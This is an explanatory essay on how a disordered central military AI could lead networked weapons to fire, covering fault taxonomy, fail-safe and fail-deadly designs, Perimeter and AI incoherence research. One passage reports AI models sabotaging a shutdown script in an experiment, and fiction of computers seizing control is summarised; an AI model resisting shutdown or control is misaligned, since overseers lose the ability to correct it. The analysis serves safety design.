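# Why the peripheral systems of a disordered AI might launch weapons, and how to prevent it

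## The scenario and the conditions it needs

Armed forces connect weapons to computers, and those computers to one another, so that what a sensor detects in one place can direct fire from another. Suppose that a military hands the coordinating work to an artificial intelligence. This AI, the centre, collects reports, works out who is where, and sends orders and information to many other computers. Each of those is a peripheral system: a computer that takes orders or information from the centre and can act on the world, for example by firing a weapon. In the scenario the centre becomes disordered, meaning that its outputs no longer follow reliably from its inputs and its assigned purpose. Peripheral systems then launch weapons, although nobody has coherently decided on an attack. The idea has no single known author. In plain steps:

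1. A military arms the peripheral systems and gives them rules about when to fire.
2. Something goes wrong in the centre, such as corrupted data, broken hardware or an AI model that has begun to produce nonsense.
3. The centre sends wrong or contradictory messages, or stops sending.
4. At some peripheral systems, the message or the silence matches a rule for firing.
5. Those systems fire before anyone intervenes.

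The link between the centre and a peripheral system may be a cable, a radio channel or a satellite relay. It carries orders and information, and usually a regular signal that the centre is still working, so a gap in the traffic may mean that the centre has stopped working. A peripheral system that is able to act does not necessarily have the authority to act. It may have to wait for a new order before each shot, or it may have standing authority, which is permission given in advance to act under stated conditions.

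Standing authority has a precedent in US policy. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were time-critical or came in overwhelming numbers. An officer who had to approve each shot at an incoming missile would often be too late. The directive's replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant partly to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Its list of possible causes of failure, quoted in a review by Human Rights Watch (2023), includes degraded communications, coding errors and spoofing. The policy may have changed since. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language reprint of a Bloomberg report,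 a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it.

The central AI is the more speculative part of the scenario, and none of the developments below amounts to one with armed computers under it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to put the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability due by 1 October 2027. People would run the headquarters, and Congress would still have to authorise it. Targeting doctrine has moved somewhat closer to the scenario. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (NDTV), Bloomberg News reviewed an April 2026 revision that envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor. At present a human initiates them. The Pentagon has also announced a network of AI agents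 to inform commanders, and an official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### Fault, error and failure

"Something goes wrong in the centre" is too loose a description to reason with, because it could mean a failure, an error or a fault. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish these in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time before something activates it.

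In an invented example, a coastal defence network has one centre and twenty missile batteries. The centre keeps a list of friendly ships and sends it to every battery once a minute. The programmers allowed for only 500 ships, so a 501st entry wipes the list. This programming mistake is the fault, and it has no effect while the list has 500 ships or fewer. When a 501st ship registers, the list in the centre's memory is wiped, and the empty list is the error. If the software rebuilt the list before the next transmission, no battery would receive a wrong one. The failure occurs when the centre sends the empty list to the batteries.

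The chain then starts again one level down. Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of one system as an external fault for every system that relies on it. Suppose each battery has standing authority to fire on any ship within ten kilometres that is missing from the list. With the list empty, every friendly ship in range now counts as a target. The battery's software does what its programmers wrote, but it has a weakness because it accepts an empty list as true. On the same account, an external fault can do harm only where the receiving system already has such a vulnerability, so the shot requires a defect in both the system that supplies the list and the battery that receives it.

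A fault need not end in a failure at all. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a chapter on the launch of US intercontinental ballistic missiles, discusses a faulty circuit board at a launch site, an incident that the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair had made public. The board would have blocked a launch if a valid order had arrived. No order came, so the fault never showed itself in behaviour. (Definitions vary. The chapter also quotes an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, under which the loss of an ability can already count as a failure, and on that wording the board arguably had failed.)

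### Where the organisation comes from

The circuit board would have prevented a launch, and most faults would seem likely to do the same. A launch is an organised sequence. The missile chapter divides the last part of it into three functions that must happen in order: communications systems carry the order to the site, the site checks that the order is authentic, and the site carries out the launch. Each function contains many smaller steps. Such a sequence can fail in far more ways than it can succeed, so it is puzzling that confusion in a distant computer could ever cause a launch.

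An example with invented numbers shows why a launch by a disordered AI would be puzzling. If a launch required ten actions in the right order, and a thoroughly confused computer chose each action at random from ten possibilities, it would complete the sequence on average once in ten billion attempts. At one attempt per second, the average wait would be about 317 years.

Fiction usually gets round this by giving the central computer a purpose. According to Hachette Australia's page on D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a defence supercomputer uses its control of nuclear weapons to subjugate humankind. When the American and Soviet leaders cut its connection to its Soviet counterpart, Colossus fires a missile to get the connection back. In Warwick Collins's *Computer One* (1993), an international network runs production, transport and commerce. According to the Publishers Weekly review (1997),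 the network sets out to kill a professor who suspects it. According to Kirkus Reviews, it is exterminating humanity as a rival species until a virus disables it.

The computers in these stories mean to do harm and can plan, which explains how the attack is organised. Their purpose also suggests remedies, since the leaders in *Colossus* can give in to the computer's demand and the enemies of Computer One can try to switch it off. A disordered central AI has no demand to meet, and switching it off would silence it, when some peripheral system may have a rule to fire if the centre goes silent. A hostile machine may also be the less likely danger. Breaking Defense (2018), in an article on the views of Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, described a military AI turning hostile as one extreme case and said other trouble was far more likely.

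Without a purpose in the centre, the organisation needed for a launch can only come from the peripheral systems, where designers and commanders put it beforehand as equipment, rules and permissions. In the missile chapter, the president's launch order is roughly as long as a tweet, taken as up to 140 characters, and the system must ensure that a valid order inevitably results in a launch. The order contains almost nothing about how to launch a missile because it triggers a procedure that is already at the site.

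If the ten actions form a stored routine that a single command starts, and the confused computer still picks one command a second at random from ten, the average wait falls from 317 years to ten seconds. Real systems authenticate their orders, which makes a valid command far harder to hit by chance. Authentication is a strong defence against noise but a weaker one against a disordered centre, which may still hold the codes that mark its messages as genuine. If the system is designed to fire when the centre falls silent (a fail-deadly design), a launch depends very little on chance, because a dead centre is always silent.

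### Five conditions

Working backwards from a single launch gives four conditions. The unit must be physically able to fire. Something must also permit it to fire, since ability alone is not enough and loaded weapons stand idle for years. The circumstances on which that permission depends must appear to hold. The fourth condition is that no person or device stops the launch before the missile leaves. A mass launch requires one more condition.

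1. The unit is able to fire.
2. It has standing authority to fire, or it accepts something that looks like an order.
3. The disorder produces the signal, or the silence, on which the unit's rules call for firing.
4. Nothing stops the launch in time.
5. Many units meet these conditions together.

A single launch needs all of the first four conditions, as the coastal batteries show. If the crews store the missiles apart from the launchers, no missile can launch when the empty list arrives. An interlock, a device that prevents firing until a separate condition is met, has the same effect on a loaded launcher.

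If the batteries are loaded but may fire only on an officer's order for each target, the empty list only fills their screens with unknown ships. Real false alarms have stopped at about this point. Warning data has misled both the American and the Russian commands into perceiving an attack, as the missile chapter notes, but a person still had to decide whether to launch. However, a battery with no standing authority to fire will still do so if the disordered centre sends it a message in the form of an officer's order and its software accepts the message.

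Disorder in the centre leads to a launch only if it meets the trigger in the peripheral systems' rules. Suppose that the fault in the ship list had instead marked every vessel at sea as friendly. The centre would be just as disordered, but the batteries would hold their fire even against an attacker, which would be a serious failure of a defence system. Designers can therefore work on the rules as well as on the centre. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive did this for lost contact. If semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms lost contact, they were not to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

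A mistaken launch could still be stopped in the interval before it happens. A battery computer could reject any list that shrinks from 500 names to none within a minute, or a crew could have thirty seconds to cancel. The crew helps only if it can tell that something is wrong. Breaking Defense pointed out that most people in a modern battle get their information from screens, and that they are not really an independent check on a machine that supplies all their data. A crew whose only display draws on the same empty list will see twenty hostile ships and let the countdown continue.

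A launch needs all four conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. (A weapon can also go off through a defect of its own, without authority or a signal, but the centre's disorder plays no part in that.) In practice, people can only make a condition unlikely, not impossible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the centre has just become disordered. A given battery is loaded half the time and has standing authority a tenth of the time, one disorder in fifty produces the trigger, and in one case out of five nobody stops the shot. If these chances are independent, multiplying them gives a one in 5,000 chance that the battery launches.

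That figure is too low, because the conditions tend to occur together. Commanders grant standing authority in a crisis, which is also when crews load every launcher and have the least time to check anything. If the battery is always loaded in a crisis, and people then miss the mistake half the time, the chance during a crisis is one in 100. Crises fill a tenth of the time in this example, so the overall chance is one in 1,000, five times the first estimate. It rises further if a crisis also makes disorder more likely, as it would if the ship list tended to fail on busy days.

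The condition that many units qualify together does not affect whether a particular battery fires, but it largely determines how bad the result is. Consider two versions of the network, one in which each of the twenty batteries keeps its own ship list with separately written software, so that the triggers are independent, and one in which all twenty depend on the centre's list. If the crisis figures still apply and each crew independently catches the mistake half the time, an average of 0.2 batteries fire per disorder in both versions. With separate lists, the chance that at least one battery fires is about 18 per cent, and the chance that ten or more fire is roughly one in 600 trillion. With the shared list, the chance of any launch drops to 2 per cent, but the chance of ten or more is about one in 85.

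A navy that judged the two networks by how often they misfired would prefer the one with the shared list, even though more than half of that network's misfires would involve at least ten batteries.

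## What it means for a central AI to be disordered

A central AI can be disordered in several ways. It may stop working, answer late or in part, send contradictory messages to different weapons batteries, or keep sending well-formed orders that serve no consistent purpose. These conditions look quite different to a remote battery, which cannot inspect the central AI and has only the messages that arrive or fail to arrive.

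### What a battery would receive

The easiest disorder to notice is a centre that stops working. After a crash, the coastal batteries get no more ship lists, but a cut cable or a jammed radio would have the same effect, so the batteries cannot tell which has happened. A centre can also stop sending messages while its processors are still running. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes systems in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) coordinates other AI programs. These programs can pass a task around in a circle, wait for one another's approval, or replan repeatedly without carrying anything out. The paper proposes an alarm that counts unfinished work and goes off if the total has not fallen after a set number of steps. It reports no experiments, and a battery would not have access to the count.

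Late and partial answers are harder to deal with. Even a correct order to cancel is useless if it arrives after the missile has left. A partial list of friendly ships may be worse than no list. If the transmission breaks off after 300 of 500 names, the other 200 ships become possible targets, whereas a battery that received nothing might have kept the last complete list. Paduraru and colleagues also mention stale data, which an outside service may return in place of current data. A stale list could arrive complete and on time, for example, but with contents that are an hour old. The battery could detect a partial list by checking the number of entries, and a stale one by checking a time stamp on the data themselves.

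In a Byzantine fault, a component sends wrong or contradictory messages to different receivers instead of simply stopping. The name comes from a puzzle about the generals of a Byzantine army, who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. In the coastal network, a centre with damaged memory might list a freighter as friendly in the messages to ten batteries and as hostile in the messages to the other ten. Each battery receives a punctual, complete message with the right codes. The contradiction comes to light only if the batteries compare what they received, and two batteries that disagree still do not know which of them has the true version. (Outvoting a Byzantine computer takes more machines than outvoting one that merely stops.)

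The last condition is the one that is more plausible with an AI centre than with older software, because a language model produces fluent, correctly formatted text whether or not the content makes sense. Suppose the centre orders a battery to track a ferry at 14:00, to fire on it at 14:01 and to protect it at 14:02. Each order is valid on its own. A battery that kept a record of its orders could detect the reversals, but commanders also reverse orders for good reasons. And a battery that carries out the 14:01 order will have fired before the order to protect the ferry arrives.

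In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 twenty times who it was, and it gave essentially the same answer every time. A version further trained on examples of insecure computer code described five incompatible identities across its twenty answers, and a reader who saw only one of these identities would have had little reason to suspect the other four.

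### A centre with a wrong purpose

A central AI that steadily pursues a wrong goal is a different case from all of these. Its orders follow reliably from its inputs, and an observer who knew the goal could predict the next order, but the orders lead to outcomes its owners did not intend. The fictional supercomputer Colossus is an example. AI researchers usually call this condition misalignment.

The messages alone may not show which condition a centre is in. A centre with a plan could send half the batteries a false list, and a Byzantine hardware fault could produce exactly the same messages. The centre with a plan differs in that its acts, taken over many occasions, together advance a goal.

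An AI can also appear to have a goal that it lacks. Graham and colleagues recount an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which AI models were told to solve a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They attribute the sabotage to ambiguous instructions, which the models resolved differently in different runs, rather than to a stable goal of surviving. A centre ordered to defend the harbour and to spare civilian ships could give the same false impression if its orders didn't say which took priority.

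### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to measure how much of an AI's error is consistent and how much is scatter. The work came out of a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. The method is to put the same question to the same model many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when the answers are right on average and all the error comes from their spread.

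In a simplified example, a centre receives the same radar picture ten times and must choose each time between hold, alert and release. Hold is always correct. We can represent hold as (1, 0, 0), alert as (0, 1, 0) and release as (0, 0, 1). One of the study's formulas measures error as the squared distance from the correct answer, so a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2.

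If the centre answers release all ten times, its average is (0, 0, 1), which is a squared distance of 2 from the correct answer. Every answer matches the average, so the whole error is bias. If it instead answers hold four times, alert three times and release three times, the average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the squared bias is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. Six of the ten answers are wrong, each by a squared distance of 2, so the average error is 1.2. The remaining 0.66 is variance, and dividing it by 1.2 gives an error-incoherence of 0.55.

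| Ten answers when hold is correct | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 release | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 hold, 3 alert, 3 release | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 9 hold, 1 release | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The centre in the bottom row has the highest error-incoherence but makes by far the fewest mistakes. The ratio describes the makeup of the errors but not their number. (With this formula and only one possible wrong answer, the ratio on a single question equals the share of right answers.) It also leaves out how much harm the errors do, so a needless alert counts as much as a needless missile launch. The difference in harm matters because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic.

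Bias does not imply a goal either. The ship-list bug would produce the same empty list on every trial, so all of its error is bias, but there is no purpose behind it. Bias and variance therefore do not correspond exactly to wrong purpose and disorder. High variance is fairly good evidence against a steady wrong goal, but high bias could come from either a goal or a plain defect.

### What the experiments found

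Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models with the same design in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, such as how they would react to being disconnected. Each model normally attempted each question at least 30 times. In the multiple-choice tests, the team also varied the worked examples that came before the question, so the spread reflects small changes in the input as well as randomness in the model's output. The main results use a related formula based on probabilities, but the squared-distance version gave much the same results.

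Sonnet 4 showed extreme scatter on one disconnection question, switching between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. The team picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it is not typical.

The firmest finding is that, on every task, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model did or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer on hard questions, which could explain the pattern, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but nearly the same accuracy. Raising the official limit on reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If the finding carries over to military command, a central AI would be most prone to incoherent errors in a long, complicated crisis.

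The cause of the correlation is less clear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the correlation but offers another explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible, so the spread might come from the questions and not from the models. The correlation may be enough for a navy that only wants to know when to distrust its central AI, but the cause would matter more if the navy hoped to reduce the spread by making that AI think less. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, also a forum post, predicts that most of the effect comes from models losing track of information they received early on. It proposes repeating that information just before the decision to see whether the mistake goes away, but it reports no such test.

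Results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a minimum. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

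The study's early presentation drew criticism for overstating the effect of model size. RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objected that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. He also argued that a powerful system with tiny bias and slightly less tiny variance would score as highly incoherent, and that nobody should find that score reassuring. Commenters writing as the paper's authors defended the experiments but conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications. In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fairly describes the data.

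Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling, which means averaging several answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and bias did not change. They note that ensembling is impractical for a series of actions in the world, because nobody can return to the starting point and try again. It is more practical for a single decision, because a centre can make the decision ten times before anyone acts on it.

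### Newer models and command systems

The models in the study were at the frontier in the summer of 2025. Much more capable ones have come out since, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on them. Two newer studies bear on the question and seem at first to disagree. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, a score that includes how consistently a model behaves from run to run.

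Graham and colleagues, by contrast, found leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI very consistent. They put 175 short, clear questions to each model 20 times and had another AI sort the answers into positions, treating two as different only if no one could sincerely hold both. On average a model held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where an even split between two would count as 2. Models given narrow extra training, like the one with five identities, were much less consistent. In two cases, mixing ordinary material into the training data brought consistency back to normal, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials. They suspect that earlier studies counted ambiguity and indifference as incoherence. They also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend when applied to the raw data of Hägele and colleagues.

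These results conflict less than they appear to. Graham and colleagues counted all the answers, including the correct ones, while error-incoherence describes only the make-up of the error. A model that answers correctly nine times in ten is fairly consistent, yet in the toy case its error-incoherence is 0.9. The tasks also differed, and an agent working through many steps has more chances to go astray than a model answering a short question.

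Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of an unintended goal. In their illustration, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. That is close to a disordered centre, but the experiments don't show how likely such a failure is. None of the models commanded anything, and each attempt began afresh, whereas a command centre runs for months and carries forward the results of its earlier decisions. The measure also needs a known correct answer, which commanders in a war often lack until afterwards. A commenter on RobertM's post also pointed out that variation is sometimes the right policy, because the best strategy in many games is partly random. A centre that sent patrol boats out by unpredictable routes would score as incoherent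 if the examiners had marked one route as correct.

### Blame between the centre and the edge

How much a disordered centre matters depends partly on how many failures start there rather than in the peripheral systems. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in civilian AI systems with a similar layout, where an orchestrator breaks up the task and assigns the pieces to executors, which carry them out with tools such as web browsers. The paper's appendix attributes 67.7 per cent of failures to the orchestrator and 32.3 per cent to the executors.

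The figures depend on how the researchers assigned blame. They ran four systems, for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the orchestrator. People then labelled each failure as an orchestrator failure, meaning bad planning or a task sent to the wrong place, or as an executor failure, meaning bad use of a tool. The appendix does not report how often the labellers agreed. The two labels also don't cover failures with causes on both sides, such as the coastal shot, which required both an empty list and a battery that accepted it.

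Zhu and colleagues give a reason to discount the orchestrator's share of failures, which they say partly explains the imbalance. A good orchestrator detects an executor's mistake and works around it, but this adds to its own load, and if it then loses track of the task, the failure is counted against the orchestrator. Still, the orchestrator accounted for most failures in all four systems, including 79 per cent in document retrieval and about 64 per cent in web browsing. This is decent evidence that coordination was the weak point in these systems with GPT-4o in charge. It would be a stretch to apply the percentages to newer models, let alone to missile batteries.

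The orchestrators often failed by losing track of the state of the task, then looping or stopping too early. An executor would have received repeated orders or none. More reasoning did not help here either. When the researchers switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning, the share of correct steps rose from 25.1 to 30.2 per cent. They think the model's own reasoning crowds out the executors' reports, which a central AI has to keep up with.

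### One launch seen from outside

A crew can reduce the risk from scatter by asking the centre more than once. Suppose it acts on a release order only if the centre answers "release" three times in a row. If the answers are independent, the scattering centre in the table passes this test about once in 37 attempts, whereas a single answer would be "release" three times in ten. The centre that always answers "release" passes every time, and its consistency would probably make the crew trust it more. A healthy centre facing a real attack would also pass every time. Repetition cannot distinguish a consistent error from a correct decision, so the crew would need evidence that did not come through the centre, such as readings from its own radar.

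An observer on the other side has less evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign officer starts out thinking a scattering centre is three times as likely as one that always answers "release". The scattering centre fires three times in ten and the other fires every time, so after one launch the odds are 0.9 to 1, or about even. Nine more answers of "release" would leave little doubt that the centre always gives that answer, because a scattering centre would give it nine more times in a row only about once in 50,000. But the officer cannot put the question to the centre again, and has to respond to a single missile at roughly even odds.

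## What a weapon system should do when the centre goes silent

When the centre stops sending, a coastal battery has no suspicious list to reject and no order to check. It cannot distinguish a crash from jamming or a missile strike on the headquarters, so its designers have to choose one response to all three in advance.

### Three responses to one lost link

A fail-safe battery responds to a fault or loss of contact by entering the least harmful state available, so it locks its launchers and waits. A railway signal that turns red when its wire breaks is also fail-safe. A fail-operational battery keeps working after the fault, so it goes on defending the coast with its own radar and the last complete ship list. Airliners' flight computers are fail-operational because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A fail-deadly battery attacks, or is permitted to attack, when it loses the centre. It might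 fire at an enemy port whose coordinates it has stored since peacetime.

| Cause of the silence | Fail-safe | Fail-operational | Fail-deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut cable in peacetime | No shots, and no defence until the repair | Some risk of firing on a friendly ship | Unprovoked attack on a foreign port |
| Jamming before a raid | The raid meets no resistance | The battery fights with less information | A raid turns into a wider war |
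| Destruction of the centre | Neither defence nor retaliation | Defence continues | Retaliation follows |

The fail-safe battery does best in the top row and worst in the bottom one, and the fail-deadly battery does the reverse. The choice between them depends on how often each cause of silence occurs and how bad each mistake would be. Two nuclear powers faced this choice during the Cold War and built very different systems.

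### Bombers that turned back

The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, might have had only minutes after a warning to get them off the ground before Soviet missiles arrived, and the warning might have been false. Its procedure, first called Fail Safe and later positive control, let commanders launch the bombers on warning alone. The crews flew to an assigned point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to proceed.

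The opposite rule would have been to carry on unless recalled. The two rules produce different results only when the radio fails. Under positive control, a bomber returns home if the transmitter is dead or its receiver is badly tuned.

Under positive control, an enemy who destroyed the headquarters would also have sent the bombers home, so the procedure needed a second source of orders that could survive an attack. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air at all times, with a general on board who could take over command. Positive control also relies on bombers being able to return. Because missiles can't, they have to wait for the order before launch. The procedure doesn't protect against a false order to proceed, which starts the disaster in the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962).

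### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried that an American strike could kill its leaders before they gave an order. Its answer was Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Nicholas Thompson described its logic in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), an article for Wired that drew on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on it. Three conditions had to hold:

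1. A senior official had switched the system on, which would happen only in a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The communication links to the General Staff, the military's central command, had gone dead.

If all three held, authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. If the links survived and no further signs of attack appeared for about 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that living leaders could still decide.

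Perimeter counts as fail-deadly because the loss of the centre permits an attack, but on this account silence was never enough, and people made the final decision. Other accounts conflict on whether people had that role. David Hoffman wrote in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it in favour of one with a crew. Former Soviet officials interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) disagreed. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, described a system that would launch automatically on a combination of light, radiation and pressure readings. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that the military leadership had rejected engineers' proposal for an automatic trigger.

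The witnesses may disagree partly because they were describing different stages. Once a command rocket was in flight, its signal could launch missiles without any action by the silo crews, so this stage was automatic even if people had launched the rocket. But this would not explain why Korobushin described the sensors as the trigger. The version with a crew has better support, since a man who worked on the system described it in detail, but it still rests on the memories of a few insiders. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published the system's rules.

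### From surviving authority to automatic authority

The case for a fail-deadly design usually runs through these steps:

1. An enemy may be able to destroy the centre before it can order retaliation.
2. To deter such an attack, retaliation must remain possible afterwards.
3. A destroyed centre cannot give an order.
4. Therefore some authority to retaliate must exist outside the centre.
5. Therefore the peripheral systems should retaliate automatically when they lose the centre.

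A central headquarters is in danger if an enemy knows where it is. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles in West Germany could hit Moscow within ten minutes, though the United States said the missiles lacked the range. A military can reduce the danger with bunkers, aircraft and several headquarters, but it can hardly eliminate it.

The claim about deterrence is also sound, as long as it does not demand certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 1 unit from destroying the centre and lose 100 units if retaliation followed. Any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent makes the attack a bad bet. An isolated crew that would obey its instructions only half the time would therefore deter this attacker fifty times over. (An attacker who is desperate, or who wrongly expects to destroy every weapon, may not be deterred by a machine either.)

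The fourth step follows from the first three, but the fifth does not, because people outside the centre can hold the authority, as the general on Looking Glass did. President Eisenhower also gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for him to decide. British prime ministers write a letter to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine, who opens it if an attack has destroyed the government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

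Supporters of automation can answer that crews may refuse to launch. Once deterrence has failed, killing millions of people in the attacking country saves nobody at home, and a decent officer might decline to do it, while a machine would not refuse on moral grounds. This argument is strong if deterrence needs certain retaliation, but much weaker if a moderate chance of it is enough. It also requires the enemy to know about the machine. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so Perimeter could not have deterred an American president who had never heard of it.

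Yarynich thought Perimeter had a different purpose, to restrain hasty people on his own side, and this is a better argument for the system. Leaders who know that retaliation will happen even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. A fail-deadly system could therefore prevent some accidental wars. But leaders are reassured if they know that someone or something able to retaliate will survive, and a crew in a bunker provides that reassurance just as well as an automatic trigger would.

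Spreading authority among people creates its own risk. If twenty commanders each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of launching their weapons wrongly, one would do so about once in 500 years, which may be more often than anyone destroys the centre. A military can reduce this risk by requiring two people to agree, or by releasing the authority only in a crisis, as Perimeter's first condition reportedly did.

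A crew cut off from the centre starts with the same silence as a computer, but it can look for evidence the designers did not think of, and it can wait when the evidence is poor.

### How much silence proves

Suppose, in an invented example, that the link to a battery fails innocently 50 times a year through storms, repairs and software crashes. An enemy destroys the centre once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 times a year on average. Each such attack also causes a silence. The chance that a given silence means an attack is then the rate of attacks divided by the rate of all silences:

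0.001 ÷ (50 + 0.001) ≈ 0.00002

About one silence in 50,000 is caused by an attack. A battery that retaliated after every silence would start an unprovoked war within a week or so.

Now add a detector for nuclear explosions. It always gives an alarm in a real attack and gives a false one in one innocent silence out of 1,000. Innocent silences with a false alarm then occur 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 times a year, and the calculation becomes:

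0.001 ÷ (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 0.02

The detector's alarm raises the probability of an attack to about a thousand times what silence alone implied, but that is still only about 2 per cent, because innocent silences are so much more common than attacks. A fail-deadly battery that depended on the detector would attack without cause about every twenty years, even though the detector is right in 999 innocent silences out of 1,000.

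If a second detector has the same false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first detector's, both give a false alarm in only one innocent silence in a million, and the chance of a real attack when both sound rises to about 95 per cent. The calculation is most likely to mislead in assuming independence, because one disorder can cause the silence and both alarms. For example, the detectors might send their readings through a computer at the centre, and when that computer fails it stops the regular signal and fills the alarm channel with nonsense.

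Suppose this happens once in ten years, or in one innocent silence out of 500. Such false combinations of silence and alarm would still be a hundred times as frequent as real attacks, so the chance that silence and two alarms mean an attack would fall to about 1 per cent.

| What the battery observes | Innocent cases per year | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50 | 0.002% |
| Silence and one alarm | 0.05 | 2% |
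| Silence and two alarms, independent errors | 0.00005 | 95% |
| Silence and two alarms, with a shared disorder once in ten years | 0.1 | 1% |

Adding a third or even a tenth detector on the same computer would barely change the bottom row. Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem either. Tests run while the centre is working show how often the detectors give false alarms on a normal day, but the calculation depends on the false-alarm rate during silences, including the rare ones caused by disorder.

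In November 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013). When officers tried to call the air-defence headquarters in Colorado, that line was dead too. Two simultaneous failures seemed very unlikely to be an accident, so bomber crews around the world ran to their aircraft. But both connections passed through a single telephone switch in Colorado, which had failed. A bomber already circling near Thule radioed the base and confirmed it was still there. The radio contact was more useful than another line through Colorado would have been, because it did not depend on the switch.

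If attacks happen only in crises, and crises fill a tenth of the time, an attack is ten times as likely during a crisis as it is on average over the year. Silence plus one alarm during a crisis would then mean an attack about 17 per cent of the time. This supports Perimeter's rule that an official must first switch the system on. The probability would rise less if innocent silences also became more common in a crisis, as they probably would once both sides began jamming.

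Waiting is another source of evidence. If 999 innocent silences out of 1,000 end within an hour, a silence that lasts longer is as informative as an alarm from the first detector. Whether a crew can afford the hour depends on its weapons. A submarine that the enemy cannot find loses little by waiting for a day, but a missile in a silo might be destroyed in the next ten minutes. A military that wants to avoid acting on silence can therefore spend money on weapons that survive an attack, which gives the people in charge time to find out what happened. (A dead computer at the centre can also stay dead for more than an hour, so waiting helps least against a serious disorder.)

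### A Patriot battery with poor contact

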